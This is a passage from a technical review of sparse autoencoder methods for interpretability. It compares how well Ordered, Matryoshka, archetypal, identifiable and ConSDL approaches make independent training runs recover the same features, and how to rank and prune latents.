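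The shared start is harmless here because the aim is to measure how far each latent moved from a known position. It is a problem when agreement between runs is used as evidence that the data determine the features, as with SAE Match and its shared seed. Brzozowski and Chung trained ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2, either from random weights or from the same cluster centres. The mean matched cosine was 0.57 with random starts and 0.93 with the shared start, although reconstruction was almost equally good. On Pythia-160M, the shared start raised the cosine from 0.80 to 0.89 and made reconstruction slightly worse.

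The effect of a shared random start seems to fade slowly during training. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained two TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from identical weights but with the data in different orders. After about 200 million activation vectors, only 30% of latents in one run still had a decoder cosine above 0.9 with any latent in the other. Between runs with different seeds, the share rose during training to 20%. The shared start therefore still explained some of the agreement at the end, but it did not preserve the numbering well, since at most 30% of latents can have matched the latent with the same index in the other run at that threshold.

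The numbering can also stay the same across runs because training barely changes some latents. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on two large text collections, the Pile and Dolma. When Ordered SAEs (a design explained below) trained on different collections shared a seed, their matched latents came in almost the same order, with a mean cosine of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that this agreement arose because the later latents had hardly moved from their starting weights. When they compared each trained dictionary with its own starting point, the order across the full dictionary had changed very little.

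When two runs share a start, it is worth comparing each latent with its starting weights. If a latent still resembles them, its resemblance to the same latent in the other run is little evidence about the data.

### Nested dropout

The other approach makes the loss depend on position, so runs can start from different weights. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, developed it for autoencoders in general. A training step works like this:

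1. Encode the input as a list of $K$ numbers, one per unit.
2. Draw a length $b$ at random, with short lengths more likely than long ones.
3. Set every number after position $b$ to zero.
4. Decode the rest and train on the reconstruction error.

If $p_b$ is the probability of drawing length $b$ and $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the error when only the first $b$ units are kept, training minimises

$$\sum_{b=1}^{K} p_b\,\mathcal{L}_b .$$

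The first unit is present in every draw, so it has to be useful alone. Unit 50 is always accompanied by the 49 before it, so it only needs to improve on their reconstruction.

Every length needs a positive probability. If the method never drew length 10, it would always keep or drop units 10 and 11 together, and swapping them would leave the loss unchanged.

For linear autoencoders, Rippel and colleagues prove that this works. An ordinary linear autoencoder finds the subspace in which the data vary most, but its units can be mixed in any invertible way without changing the output. With nested dropout and decoder directions at right angles to each other, the best solution is the list of principal components, in order of how much variance each explains. (The signs remain arbitrary, and so does the order of components that explain equal variance.)

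The proof relies on the fact that the first principal component is the best single direction, the first two are the best pair, and so on for every length. One solution therefore minimises all the terms of the loss at once, and improving a short prefix never makes a longer one worse. Sparse dictionaries don't generally have this property.

Late units also get little training. In one of Rippel and colleagues' examples, only about 0.5% of draws went past unit 50, and the chance of reaching unit 100 was about 3 in 100,000. They address this with unit sweeping, which freezes the early units once they have converged and keeps training the rest.

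### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to SAEs with a small number of prefixes, mainly to reduce absorption. Its SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have five prefix sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents.

The encoder computes one code for each input, as usual. The decoder then reconstructs the input five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

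$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in S} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $S$ is the set of prefix sizes and $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (There is also a term that revives dead latents.)

The three-latent SAE from earlier shows how this breaks the symmetry. On the input $(1.2, 1.6)$, only the latent with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ is active. Suppose the prefix sizes are 1, 2 and 3. If that latent comes third, the first two prefixes return zero, with a squared error of 4 each, so the loss is 8. If it comes first, all three prefixes reconstruct the input exactly and the loss is 0. The ordinary SAE loss is 0 in both cases.

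With five fixed prefixes, though, the loss determines only which group a latent belongs to. Swapping two latents in the same group changes none of the five reconstructions. The last group contains 34,816 latents, more than half the dictionary, and their order is as arbitrary as in an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new prefix sizes for each batch, which can distinguish many more positions over training, but used fixed sizes on Gemma because these did slightly better in their evaluations.

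The nesting did what they designed it for. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70% and training took about 50% longer. (With three sizes, Peter and Søgaard report that each training step took about 1.25 times as long.)

They did not test agreement between seeds. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same high-value features recur across runs. Two runs could each place general features before specific ones and still learn different general features.

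### Ordered SAEs and the orderedness score

An Ordered SAE gives weight to every prefix, as nested dropout does. For a dictionary of width $M$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordered}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{M} p_\ell\,\|x - \hat{x}_{1:\ell}\|_2^2 , \qquad p_\ell > 0 .$$

TopK first selects the active latents from the whole dictionary, and each prefix then uses those that fall within its first $\ell$ positions. (In one place, Wang and colleagues stop the sum at the number of active latents instead of the width. Their proof uses the full width, which is also what an order over the whole dictionary requires.)

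To measure whether two runs agree on the order, they match the latents with the Hungarian algorithm and compare the positions of each pair. If latent $j$ in one run matches latent $\mu(j)$ in the other, the orderedness score is

$$\text{Ord} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{M}(j - \mu(j))^2}{M(M^2-1)} .$$

This is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when every latent has the same index as its partner, averages 0 for unrelated orders and equals −1 when one order reverses the other. In the three-latent example, the second run stored the directions in the order $d_3, d_1, d_2$, so the partners of latents 1, 2 and 3 are at positions 2, 3 and 1. The squared differences in position sum to 6, which gives a score of −0.5.

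We still need to match latents when the score is high. In a dictionary with 4,096 latents, an orderedness of 0.8 means that partners are about 750 positions apart (root mean square). Coarse groups can also produce a high score. If two Matryoshka SAEs with the five groups above had the same features in each group, but in random order within it, they would score about 0.83.

Orderedness also doesn't measure how good the matches are, because the Hungarian algorithm assigns a partner even to a latent with no real counterpart. Wang and colleagues therefore report it alongside stability, the mean cosine similarity between matched latents.

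### Results on synthetic data

For their main synthetic test, Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 inputs from 100 known directions in 80 dimensions, with five directions active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, which gave the dictionary a true order to recover. They trained ten seeds of each type of SAE.

| SAE type | Stability between runs | Stability against the truth | Orderedness against the truth | Reconstruction error |
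|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The Ordered SAEs did better than the plain TopK SAEs on every measure, including reconstruction error, where they shouldn't have an advantage. A plain TopK SAE with the same weights as an Ordered SAE would have the same reconstruction error, so the plain SAEs must have stopped far short of their best solution. Some of the gain in stability may therefore come from better optimisation rather than from the order itself.

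Wang and colleagues were also surprised by the low error, and ran a second test based on Song and colleagues' synthetic data, with 32 directions in 16 dimensions and three active at a time. When all directions were about equally common, Ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all had a stability of about 0.9 against the true directions. The Ordered SAEs had an orderedness of about 0.5 but reconstructed worse than the plain ones. In this test, the ordered loss produced an order without making the features more reproducible. I expect this trade-off is more typical, since the baselines were working properly.

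### Results on language models

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, 80 of them active on each token. The Ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the Matryoshka SAEs, so they compared checkpoints with similar losses, using nine seeds of each type, or 36 pairs per type.

The Ordered SAEs had the most consistent order, with an average orderedness of almost 0.8. Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes scored about 0 within their first 128 latents, which form a single group, and around 0.5 over longer stretches. This is expected, because their loss orders the groups but not the latents within them.

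The Ordered SAEs did less well on stability. Among the earliest latents, they were more stable than the Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Over the whole dictionary, they were less stable than either Matryoshka type.

The pattern on Pythia-70M was similar, but the Ordered SAEs had a smaller advantage. After 50 million training tokens, they had higher orderedness than both alternatives beyond the first 128 latents. They were more stable than random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs only up to about 128 latents, and fixed-prefix Matryoshka SAEs were more stable than either. Comparing a run on the Pile with a run on Dolma, from different seeds, lowered the scores by a further 0.1 to 0.2.

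Weak training of the later latents would explain much of this. A latent near the end of the dictionary appears in only a few of the prefixes, so it receives little of the training signal, and Wang and colleagues did not use unit sweeping on the language models. The later latents would then keep nearly random directions that differ between runs with different seeds but are the same in runs that share a seed, which fits the near-perfect order Wang and colleagues found across datasets.

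The same problem complicates another of their results. When they inserted latents from Ordered SAEs with 65,536 latents into the corresponding SAEs with 4,096, 34% of the inserted latents improved reconstruction, compared with 74% for BatchTopK SAEs. They conclude that the smaller Ordered SAE had missed fewer features. But 65% of the inserted latents made reconstruction worse, which would also happen if those latents were poorly trained.

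Ordered SAEs take more compute to train because the loss covers many more prefixes, and Wang and colleagues found them sensitive to the choice of prefix weights. For now, the evidence supports using the order for the first thousand or so latents of a dictionary like the Gemma one, but still matching them by direction.

### A counterexample to the recovery theorem

Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that any global minimum of the ordered loss recovers the true directions exactly, in order from most to least frequently active. The theorem assumes that the data are exact sparse combinations of these directions, that the directions satisfy the spark condition, and that activations are nonnegative. A small calculation shows that the theorem is false, but the experimental results above don't depend on it.

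In a simple example, the two true directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.707, 0.707)$, which are 45° apart, and only one is active at a time. Two of the three samples equal the first direction, and the third equals the second. The SAE has two latents and $k = 1$, and each of the two prefixes has a weight of one half. These data meet the theorem's conditions. They also determine the two directions, since no other pair reconstructs all three samples perfectly with one active latent.

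| Solution | Error with the first latent only | Error with both latents | Ordered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true dictionary, in the true order | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One direction along the main axis, used for every sample | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.382 |

The errors are totals over the three samples. With the true dictionary, the first prefix reconstructs the two common samples but returns zero for the rare one, which has length 1, giving a squared error of 1. The main axis of the data lies about 13° from the first direction and 32° from the second. Reconstructing every sample along this axis gives squared errors of 0.053, 0.053 and 0.276. Adding the second latent doesn't change these errors because it is never active.

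No other solution has a loss below 0.382. Any sample that uses the second latent contributes at least 0.5 to the loss, because the first prefix returns zero for that sample. The best solution therefore uses only the first latent, and the main axis is the best direction for that latent.

This contradicts the lemma on which the theorem rests. The lemma says that any minimum of the ordered loss also minimises the error of the full dictionary, which in this setting means perfect reconstruction. The proof supposes that some error remains and tries to reduce it by turning the last latent's direction slightly, which affects no shorter prefix. To find a useful turn, it multiplies the remaining error $r_i$ on each sample by the last latent's activation $z_i$ and adds up the results:

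$$v = \sum_i z_i\, r_i .$$

In the proof, $v$ is assumed to be nonzero because neither the errors nor the activations are all zero, but the terms in $v$ can cancel. Turning the direction also lowers the loss only if $v$ has a component perpendicular to it, and at an optimum that component must be zero. The proof has a separate case for an unused last latent, based on the claim that removing it would lower the loss. In the example, removing it leaves the loss unchanged at 0.382.

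Putting less weight on the first prefix fixes this example. The true dictionary's loss equals that weight, so the true dictionary is preferred whenever the weight is below 0.382. But when overlapping features are active together, no positive weight makes the true activations optimal. Suppose $k = 2$ and an input is the sum of the two directions, so both true activations are 1. Raising the first activation to $1 + \delta$ lowers the first prefix's error by about $1.41\delta$ and raises the full error by only $\delta^2$. At any positive weight, a small enough $\delta$ therefore lowers the total loss.

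The best single direction here is a blend of the two features, which is better than either feature alone. Unlike the first principal component, this blend is not part of the best pair. An ordered loss may therefore make early latents more repeatable partly by making them blends of features.

Matching the theorem's order is a separate problem, because the loss depends on how much error a latent removes, not on how often it fires. Suppose one feature is active on three samples with strength 1, and another, at right angles to it, is active on one sample with strength 2. The first prefix leaves an error of 4 if the frequent feature comes first and 3 if the rare one does, so the loss is lower with the rare feature first. If the rare feature's strength were $\sqrt{3}$, the two features would remove equal amounts of error, and either order would give the same loss.

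## Training so that runs find the same features

Ordered SAEs mainly make the order of the latents repeatable. Other methods try to make independent runs learn the same features but leave their order arbitrary, so the latents usually still need to be matched across runs afterwards.

### Archetypal SAEs

In an ordinary SAE, a decoder direction can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead make each direction a weighted average of real activation vectors. They first run k-means, a clustering algorithm, on the activation vectors and keep the cluster centres $c_j$. Direction $i$ is then

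$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1 .$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ but not the centres. With centres $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, equal weights give $(1.5, 1.5)$, but no choice of weights gives a direction along $(1, 0)$. Nonnegative codes also cannot reconstruct the input $(1, 0)$ exactly. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from its weighted average.

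On DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the mean cosine similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.927 for relaxed archetypal SAEs and 0.542 for TopK SAEs. The two methods explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%, respectively).

But the archetypal runs all started from the same cluster centres, while the TopK runs started from different random weights. Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start, using the example code that Fel and colleagues had published:

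| SAE | DINOv2: matched cosine | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: matched cosine | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

With the shared start, TopK SAEs agreed more than archetypal ones and reconstructed better. The constraint therefore can't be what produces the high agreement.

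Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random weights. At the start, the average cosine distance from a direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run was 0.88, about what unrelated directions would give. After 50 million tokens it had fallen to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK SAEs. The archetypal constraint therefore slowed convergence, even though the two archetypal runs still shared their cluster centres. They call this movement towards a common solution "stabilisation", to distinguish it from agreement at the end of training.

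The cosine score may also have favoured archetypal SAEs if all the activation vectors shared an offset. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would remove such an offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation step in the public code. The reported stable ranks are consistent with an offset. Stable rank is the total squared length of the dictionary divided by the part along its strongest direction, and it was 5.9 for the archetypal dictionary and 142 for TopK. A single direction therefore accounts for about 17% of the archetypal dictionary's squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues treat a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, but a shared offset would also lower it. An offset of that size couldn't produce cosines near 0.93 on its own, so the shared start is probably the larger problem.

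The critique covers one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings. It also does not address some of the original evidence. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether any single latent could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were about 95% accurate and ordinary SAEs 80% to 83%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on how many objects the dataset contains. This is a large gain for archetypal SAEs, but the ordinary SAEs again did not start from cluster centres. Testing a TopK SAE that did would show whether the constraint causes the gain.

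### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung have a method of their own, *Aligned Training* (2026), which constrains the encoder. It sets the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to 1. With a freely learned vector $a_i$ and a decoder direction of length 1, the encoder row is

$$w_i = a_i + (1 - a_i \cdot d_i)\,d_i .$$

If the input is $f d_i$ and there are no biases, the latent's pre-activation is then exactly $f$. A linear encoder can always satisfy this part of the round-trip property, though not the whole property.

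Aligned SAEs had a higher mean maximum cosine similarity between runs than standard TopK SAEs. The gap opened early and widened throughout training, so a shared start is unlikely to explain it. The improvement was similar with 50 million and 500 million training tokens. Brzozowski and Chung report that the method also improves reconstruction and reduces dead latents, without adding a setting to tune. They tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, so its value for larger models is unknown.

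### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson and colleagues change a TopK SAE in three ways to make its dictionary and codes more reproducible, and call the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE). The first change is AbsTopK, which allows negative activations, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite.

The second change is a penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together. For each input, it takes the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest absolute pre-activations and computes

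$$\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i \ne j \in S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 .$$

This equals zero when all the directions in $S$ are at right angles to each other. Less overlap makes it harder for two different sparse codes to give the same reconstruction.

The third change is a stronger encoder that runs in five steps:

$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}\big(S_{\text{enc}}\,z^{(t-1)} + W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0 .$$

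The first step is an ordinary encoder pass. Each later step uses the learned matrix $S_{\text{enc}}$ to correct for interference between the latents chosen so far.

On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions, the three changes together made runs almost identical, with a matched cosine of 0.999. Results on real activations were less encouraging. In the table, code overlap is the share of active latents that two runs have in common after matching.

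| Version | Pythia-160M: error | Matched cosine | Code overlap | DINOv2: error | Matched cosine | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

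Most of the gain on Pythia comes from allowing negative activations, and adding the penalty to that lowers agreement. On DINOv2, however, the penalty raises code overlap. The five-step encoder gives the best reconstruction, but its runs agree less than those of plain TopK. So on these two models, no version beats TopK on both reconstruction and agreement.

The effect on downstream use was also mixed. On Pythia, all four versions did about equally well at detecting known concepts from a few latents. In a test that removes a misleading cue from a classifier by zeroing latents, TopK scored 0.381 and the others scored between 0.293 and 0.348. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test favours TopK because a zero in TopK clearly means that a feature is absent. A signed latent is also harder to label, because its explanation has to cover both positive and negative values.

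The penalty adds almost no training time. The five-step encoder raised training time from about four hours to five, and its matrix $S_{\text{enc}}$ has an entry for every pair of latents. That is 16.8 million entries at width 4,096, more than the encoder and decoder have combined, and it would be 4.3 billion at width 65,536. The five-step encoder would need a more compact matrix to scale to large dictionaries.

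### Optimising the code for each input

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), the method that *Beyond SAEs* introduced in October 2026, removes the encoder altogether. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each input, search for the nonnegative code $a$ that minimises $\tfrac12\|x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}a\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$, using 30 steps of a standard iterative algorithm.
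2. Keep the selected latents but refit their activations without the L1 penalty, which had shrunk them.
3. Hold the codes fixed and update the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty on very similar directions that are active together.

An encoder can overestimate activations when latent directions overlap. Suppose two latents have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and both are active with strength 1, so the input is $(1.6, 0.8)$. An encoder whose rows equal the decoder directions returns 1.6 for both latents, because each row also has a positive dot product with the other direction. With $\lambda = 0.16$, the search in the first step returns 0.9 for both, and refitting raises them to the correct value of 1. Training could adjust the encoder's rows to correct the error for this pair, but not for every pair in an overcomplete dictionary.

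Such errors are common on synthetic data. With 3,072 true directions in 768 dimensions, optimising the codes of a trained TopK SAE with its dictionary fixed raised their correlation with the true codes from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 directions, the SAE had recovered almost none of the dictionary, and the correlation stayed at 0.02. Improving the codes after training can't fix a bad dictionary, which is a good reason to use better codes during training. ConSDL recovered the true directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. But these data suit the method well, because every input is a sparse nonnegative combination of fixed directions.

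On real activations, the paper compares ConSDL with six other methods across four models, three widths and three sparsity levels. ConSDL averaged a matched cosine of 0.84 and a code correlation of 0.78, which are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six baselines. That average includes Matryoshka SAEs, which scored only 0.53 and 0.51 and were designed for a different purpose. ConSDL's gains over the baseline with the highest average on each measure are smaller, at 1.9% and 13.3%. The table compares ConSDL with the strongest baseline for each model.

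| Model | Matched cosine | Change from strongest baseline | Code correlation | Change from strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.78 | +4.8% | 0.73 | +16.8% |
| DINOv2 | 0.84 | +1.6% | 0.78 | +14.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.85 | −0.8% | 0.77 | +1.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.88 | +2.3% | 0.82 | +9.6% |

ConSDL's advantage is mainly in the codes, and it almost disappears on Pythia, where an ordinary ReLU SAE reached 0.76. The seeds changed the data order as well as the starting weights, which makes agreement harder and the test more demanding. But the researchers chose the sparsity penalties for ConSDL and the ReLU SAE partly by how well runs agreed, while the TopK methods used the target $k$. This favours ConSDL somewhat over the TopK methods, although on CLIP several other penalty settings also beat the best baseline.

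The same experiments include an independent test of iSAE, without its five-step encoder. Its average matched cosine was slightly higher than TopK's (0.77 against 0.73), but its code correlation was much lower (0.43 against 0.69). In a separate comparison on CLIP, iSAE had the higher code correlation, 0.59 against 0.50. ConSDL's code correlation also differed between two comparisons at that width and sparsity, from 0.66 to 0.74. The correlations seem to depend on how they were measured, so small differences are weak evidence.

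With 12,288 latents on Pythia, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token to train as TopK, and about 22 times as long to compute codes afterwards, not counting the time to run the language model. Because ConSDL has no encoder rows, a latent's activation also depends on the rest of the dictionary, so deleting one latent can change the activations of others. The experiments cover only models with 768-dimensional activations.

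Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed group bias adaptation, which assigns latents to groups with different target firing frequencies and adjusts the encoder biases until the latents meet those targets. Cho and colleagues (2025) train the SAE on text that the language model itself generated, because outside text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, both methods improved consistency.

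### Training several SAEs together

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, reward agreement directly. Their method, Mutual Feature Regularization, trains $N$ SAEs in parallel and adds a penalty based on the mean maximum cosine between each pair:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - \text{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\big).$$

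It also restarts an SAE from new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

On synthetic data, the method recovered more of the true features. The restarts may account for much of the improvement, since adding the penalty to the restarts changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%. On GPT-2, the full method reduced reconstruction loss by up to 21%, but the SAEs trained on only 2 million tokens, far too few to show whether the gain would last.

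Agreement within such a group is weak evidence about the data, because the SAEs were trained to agree. A fairer test would be to train two groups separately and compare SAEs across them. The penalty also adds computation to training, since every pair of dictionaries has to be compared repeatedly.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this problem by training SAEs independently and combining them afterward. They pool the decoder directions, remove near-duplicates, and estimate how often each remaining direction reappears across runs. They then initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible directions and train it briefly. This SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE and did about as well on a set of downstream tests, while an SAE built from the least reproducible directions did much worse. A modest number of source runs was enough, but training them still multiplies the compute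 required.

Further training made some of the selected directions less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can help reconstruction. Building two such SAEs from separate sets of runs would test whether the selection itself is repeatable.

Matching becomes unnecessary when several layers or models share one code. A crosscoder, a design that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, combines activation vectors from several layers into a single code $z$ and reconstructs each layer $\ell$ with its own decoder:

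$$\hat{x}^{(\ell)} = b^{(\ell)} + W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}\,z .$$

Latent 500 then has a direction in every layer, and all of these directions share the same activation. Universal SAEs apply the idea to different vision models, and Li notes that this aligns the models' concepts by construction.

This solves the matching problem within one training run but not between runs. The order of the latents is still arbitrary, so a second crosscoder will have them in a different order, and it may also learn different features. A shared code doesn't guarantee that a feature matters in every layer, because its decoder vector in some layers can be close to zero.

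### Agreement is not correctness

A developer could make runs agree perfectly by generating one random dictionary, freezing it and using it in every run. PW-MCC would be exactly 1, even though the directions were not learned from the data. Using the same frozen encoder in every run as well would make the codes identical.

Such a dictionary might reconstruct fairly well. When Li trained only the encoder and left the decoder directions random, the SAEs left 18.5% of the variance in DINOv2's layer 6 unexplained, compared with 10.5% for fully trained SAEs. For SigLIP, the figures were 14.0% and 9.6%. The random dictionaries needed two to four times as many active latents as the trained ones, so reconstruction is a useful check only at equal sparsity.

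Independent runs can also learn the same false features. In experiments on synthetic data, Marks and colleagues found clusters of about 5 to 15 latents per SAE that closely matched latents in the other run but resembled none of the true features. These latents were rarely active, so checking firing rates would have helped identify them.

Duplicate latents can also inflate agreement. ConSDL without its penalty on similar directions had a matched cosine of 0.85 on CLIP, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But nearly half of the 12,288 latents in the version without the penalty were near-copies of others, and removing them lowered its score to 0.78. *Beyond SAEs* therefore also reports the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated.

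Still, agreement between independent runs is informative. If the data determine a single dictionary, two runs that learn very different ones can't both be right. In the synthetic experiments of *Beyond SAEs*, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes, across methods and settings. None of those methods forced its runs to agree, so the result doesn't extend to frozen dictionaries or shared starts.

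Showing convincingly that a method improves agreement therefore requires runs with different starting weights, and an agreement score from before training to compare with the final one. The method should match a standard SAE on reconstruction at equal sparsity without adding many dead or duplicate latents, and it should recover known features in synthetic data. It also has to remain useful for its purpose. For labelling, that could mean detecting known concepts from a few latents. For interventions, the best check is whether ablating matched latents has the same effect, which Li has tested only on ordinary ReLU SAEs.

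For most purposes, aligned training looks like the best method to try first, because it takes little computation and keeps the usual nonnegative codes. ConSDL makes more sense when two runs must have similar activations and the extra computation is acceptable. The scores in the table come from different experiments, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Effect on agreement | Cost | Main reservation |
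|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | Matched cosine of 0.93, against 0.54 for TopK | Clustering; worse reconstruction in the later tests | The gain came largely from a shared start |
| Aligned training | Higher than TopK, with a gap that widens during training | No new setting to tune | Tested on two small models |
| AbsTopK | On Pythia, cosine rises from 0.81 to 0.87 and code overlap from 0.40 to 0.63 | Slightly worse reconstruction | Each label has to cover two signs |
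| iSAE with five-step encoder | On Pythia, cosine falls from 0.81 to 0.80 and code overlap from 0.40 to 0.38 | About a quarter more training time; a matrix that grows with the square of the width | Near-perfect agreement only on synthetic data |
| ConSDL | Cosine of 0.84 and code correlation of 0.78, against 0.73 and 0.69 for TopK | About 10 times the training time at the largest width | Little gain over the best baseline on Pythia |
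| Mutual Feature Regularization | Rises within a group because the loss rewards it | Several SAEs trained in parallel | Doesn't show that separate groups agree |
| Pooling reproducible directions | Most starting directions recur across runs | Several full training runs | Further training makes some directions less reproducible |
| Crosscoders and Universal SAEs | Aligned across layers or models within one run | Activations from every layer or model | Separate runs can still differ |

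## Ranking and selecting features

An SAE has far more latents than most users can inspect, so they have to choose which ones to study or keep. Because of permutation invariance, they can sort the latents by any statistic without changing the SAE's output. What the SAE computes changes only when they then keep the first $G$ latents and drop the rest.

### Cutting a sorted dictionary

Peter and Søgaard use the freedom to reorder latents to get small SAEs out of large ones. They call an SAE a progressive coder if its first $G$ latents reconstruct well for any $G$. A user can then trade accuracy for speed by choosing $G$. When codes are very sparse, encoding takes about six times as much computation as decoding, and the computation for encoding is proportional to the number of latents. Keeping half the latents therefore saves nearly half the total computation.

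TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents were trained on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. On 100,000 new tokens, the latents' firing frequency and mean squared activation both fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.0 and −1.3, and even faster among the lowest-ranked latents. A small share of the latents therefore accounted for most of the firings and most of the total squared activation.

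One experiment compared three ways of ordering an SAE's latents before keeping only the first $G$: by mean squared activation, by frequency, and unsorted. $k$ was lowered in proportion to $G$, so an SAE with 65,536 latents and $k = 256$ would use $k = 64$ when cut to 16,384 latents. Sorting by mean squared activation gave the lowest reconstruction error at every cut. The unsorted order is a fair baseline because the first $G$ latents of an ordinary SAE are in effect a random sample.

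A large SAE cut this way performed about as well as an SAE trained from scratch at the smaller size. The first 16,384 latents of the widest SAE even outperformed the SAE trained at that width. But the first 16,384 latents of the 32,768-wide SAE did better still, so removing a larger share of the latents reduces performance. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting. If a wide SAE splits one feature among four latents and the cut keeps only the strongest, the small SAE covers only part of the feature.

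Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct well from short prefixes of their latents, reconstructed better than sorted ordinary SAEs at every cutoff. Sorting a Matryoshka SAE's latents improved its reconstruction further, as expected, since the loss orders the groups but not the latents within them.

However, the ordinary TopK SAEs were more interpretable than the Matryoshka SAEs. Peter and Søgaard had Llama 3.1 70B explain each sampled latent and predict its activations from that explanation. The predictions correlated better with the true activations for the ordinary SAEs. The ordinary SAEs also did slightly better on a second test, in which the model judged whether highlighted tokens really activated the latent.

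This trade-off may be smaller for dictionaries that have been cut. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the mean correlation was 0.74 for the innermost group and 0.57 for the outermost, so a cut would keep the more interpretable latents. Peter and Søgaard did not score the sorted SAEs separately because sorting doesn't change any latent. But cutting a sorted dictionary changes which latents are in the average, and in a TopK SAE it can also change when the remaining latents fire.

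### Which statistic to sort by

Frequency and mean squared activation can rank the same latents in opposite orders. Suppose latent A fires on 10% of inputs, with a mean squared activation of 1 when active, and latent B fires on 1%, with a mean squared activation of 25 when active. Frequency ranks A first, but mean squared activation over all inputs ranks B first, since it is $0.10 \times 1 = 0.10$ for A and $0.01 \times 25 = 0.25$ for B.

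A short calculation shows why the second ranking suits reconstruction. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. Deleting latent $i$ and leaving the other activations alone changes the error to $r + z_i d_i$. Since $d_i$ has length 1, the mean squared error rises by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r + z_i d_i\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|r\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[z_i^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[z_i\, r \cdot d_i].$$

If training has found the best overall strength for the latent, the last term is zero, because otherwise making the latent slightly stronger or weaker would reduce the error. The mean squared activation is then exactly the error that deleting the latent adds. Deleting B costs 0.25 and deleting A costs 0.10. (An L1 penalty shrinks activations, which makes the last term positive and the true cost higher. In a TopK SAE, another latent can fill the vacant place, which usually makes the cost lower.)

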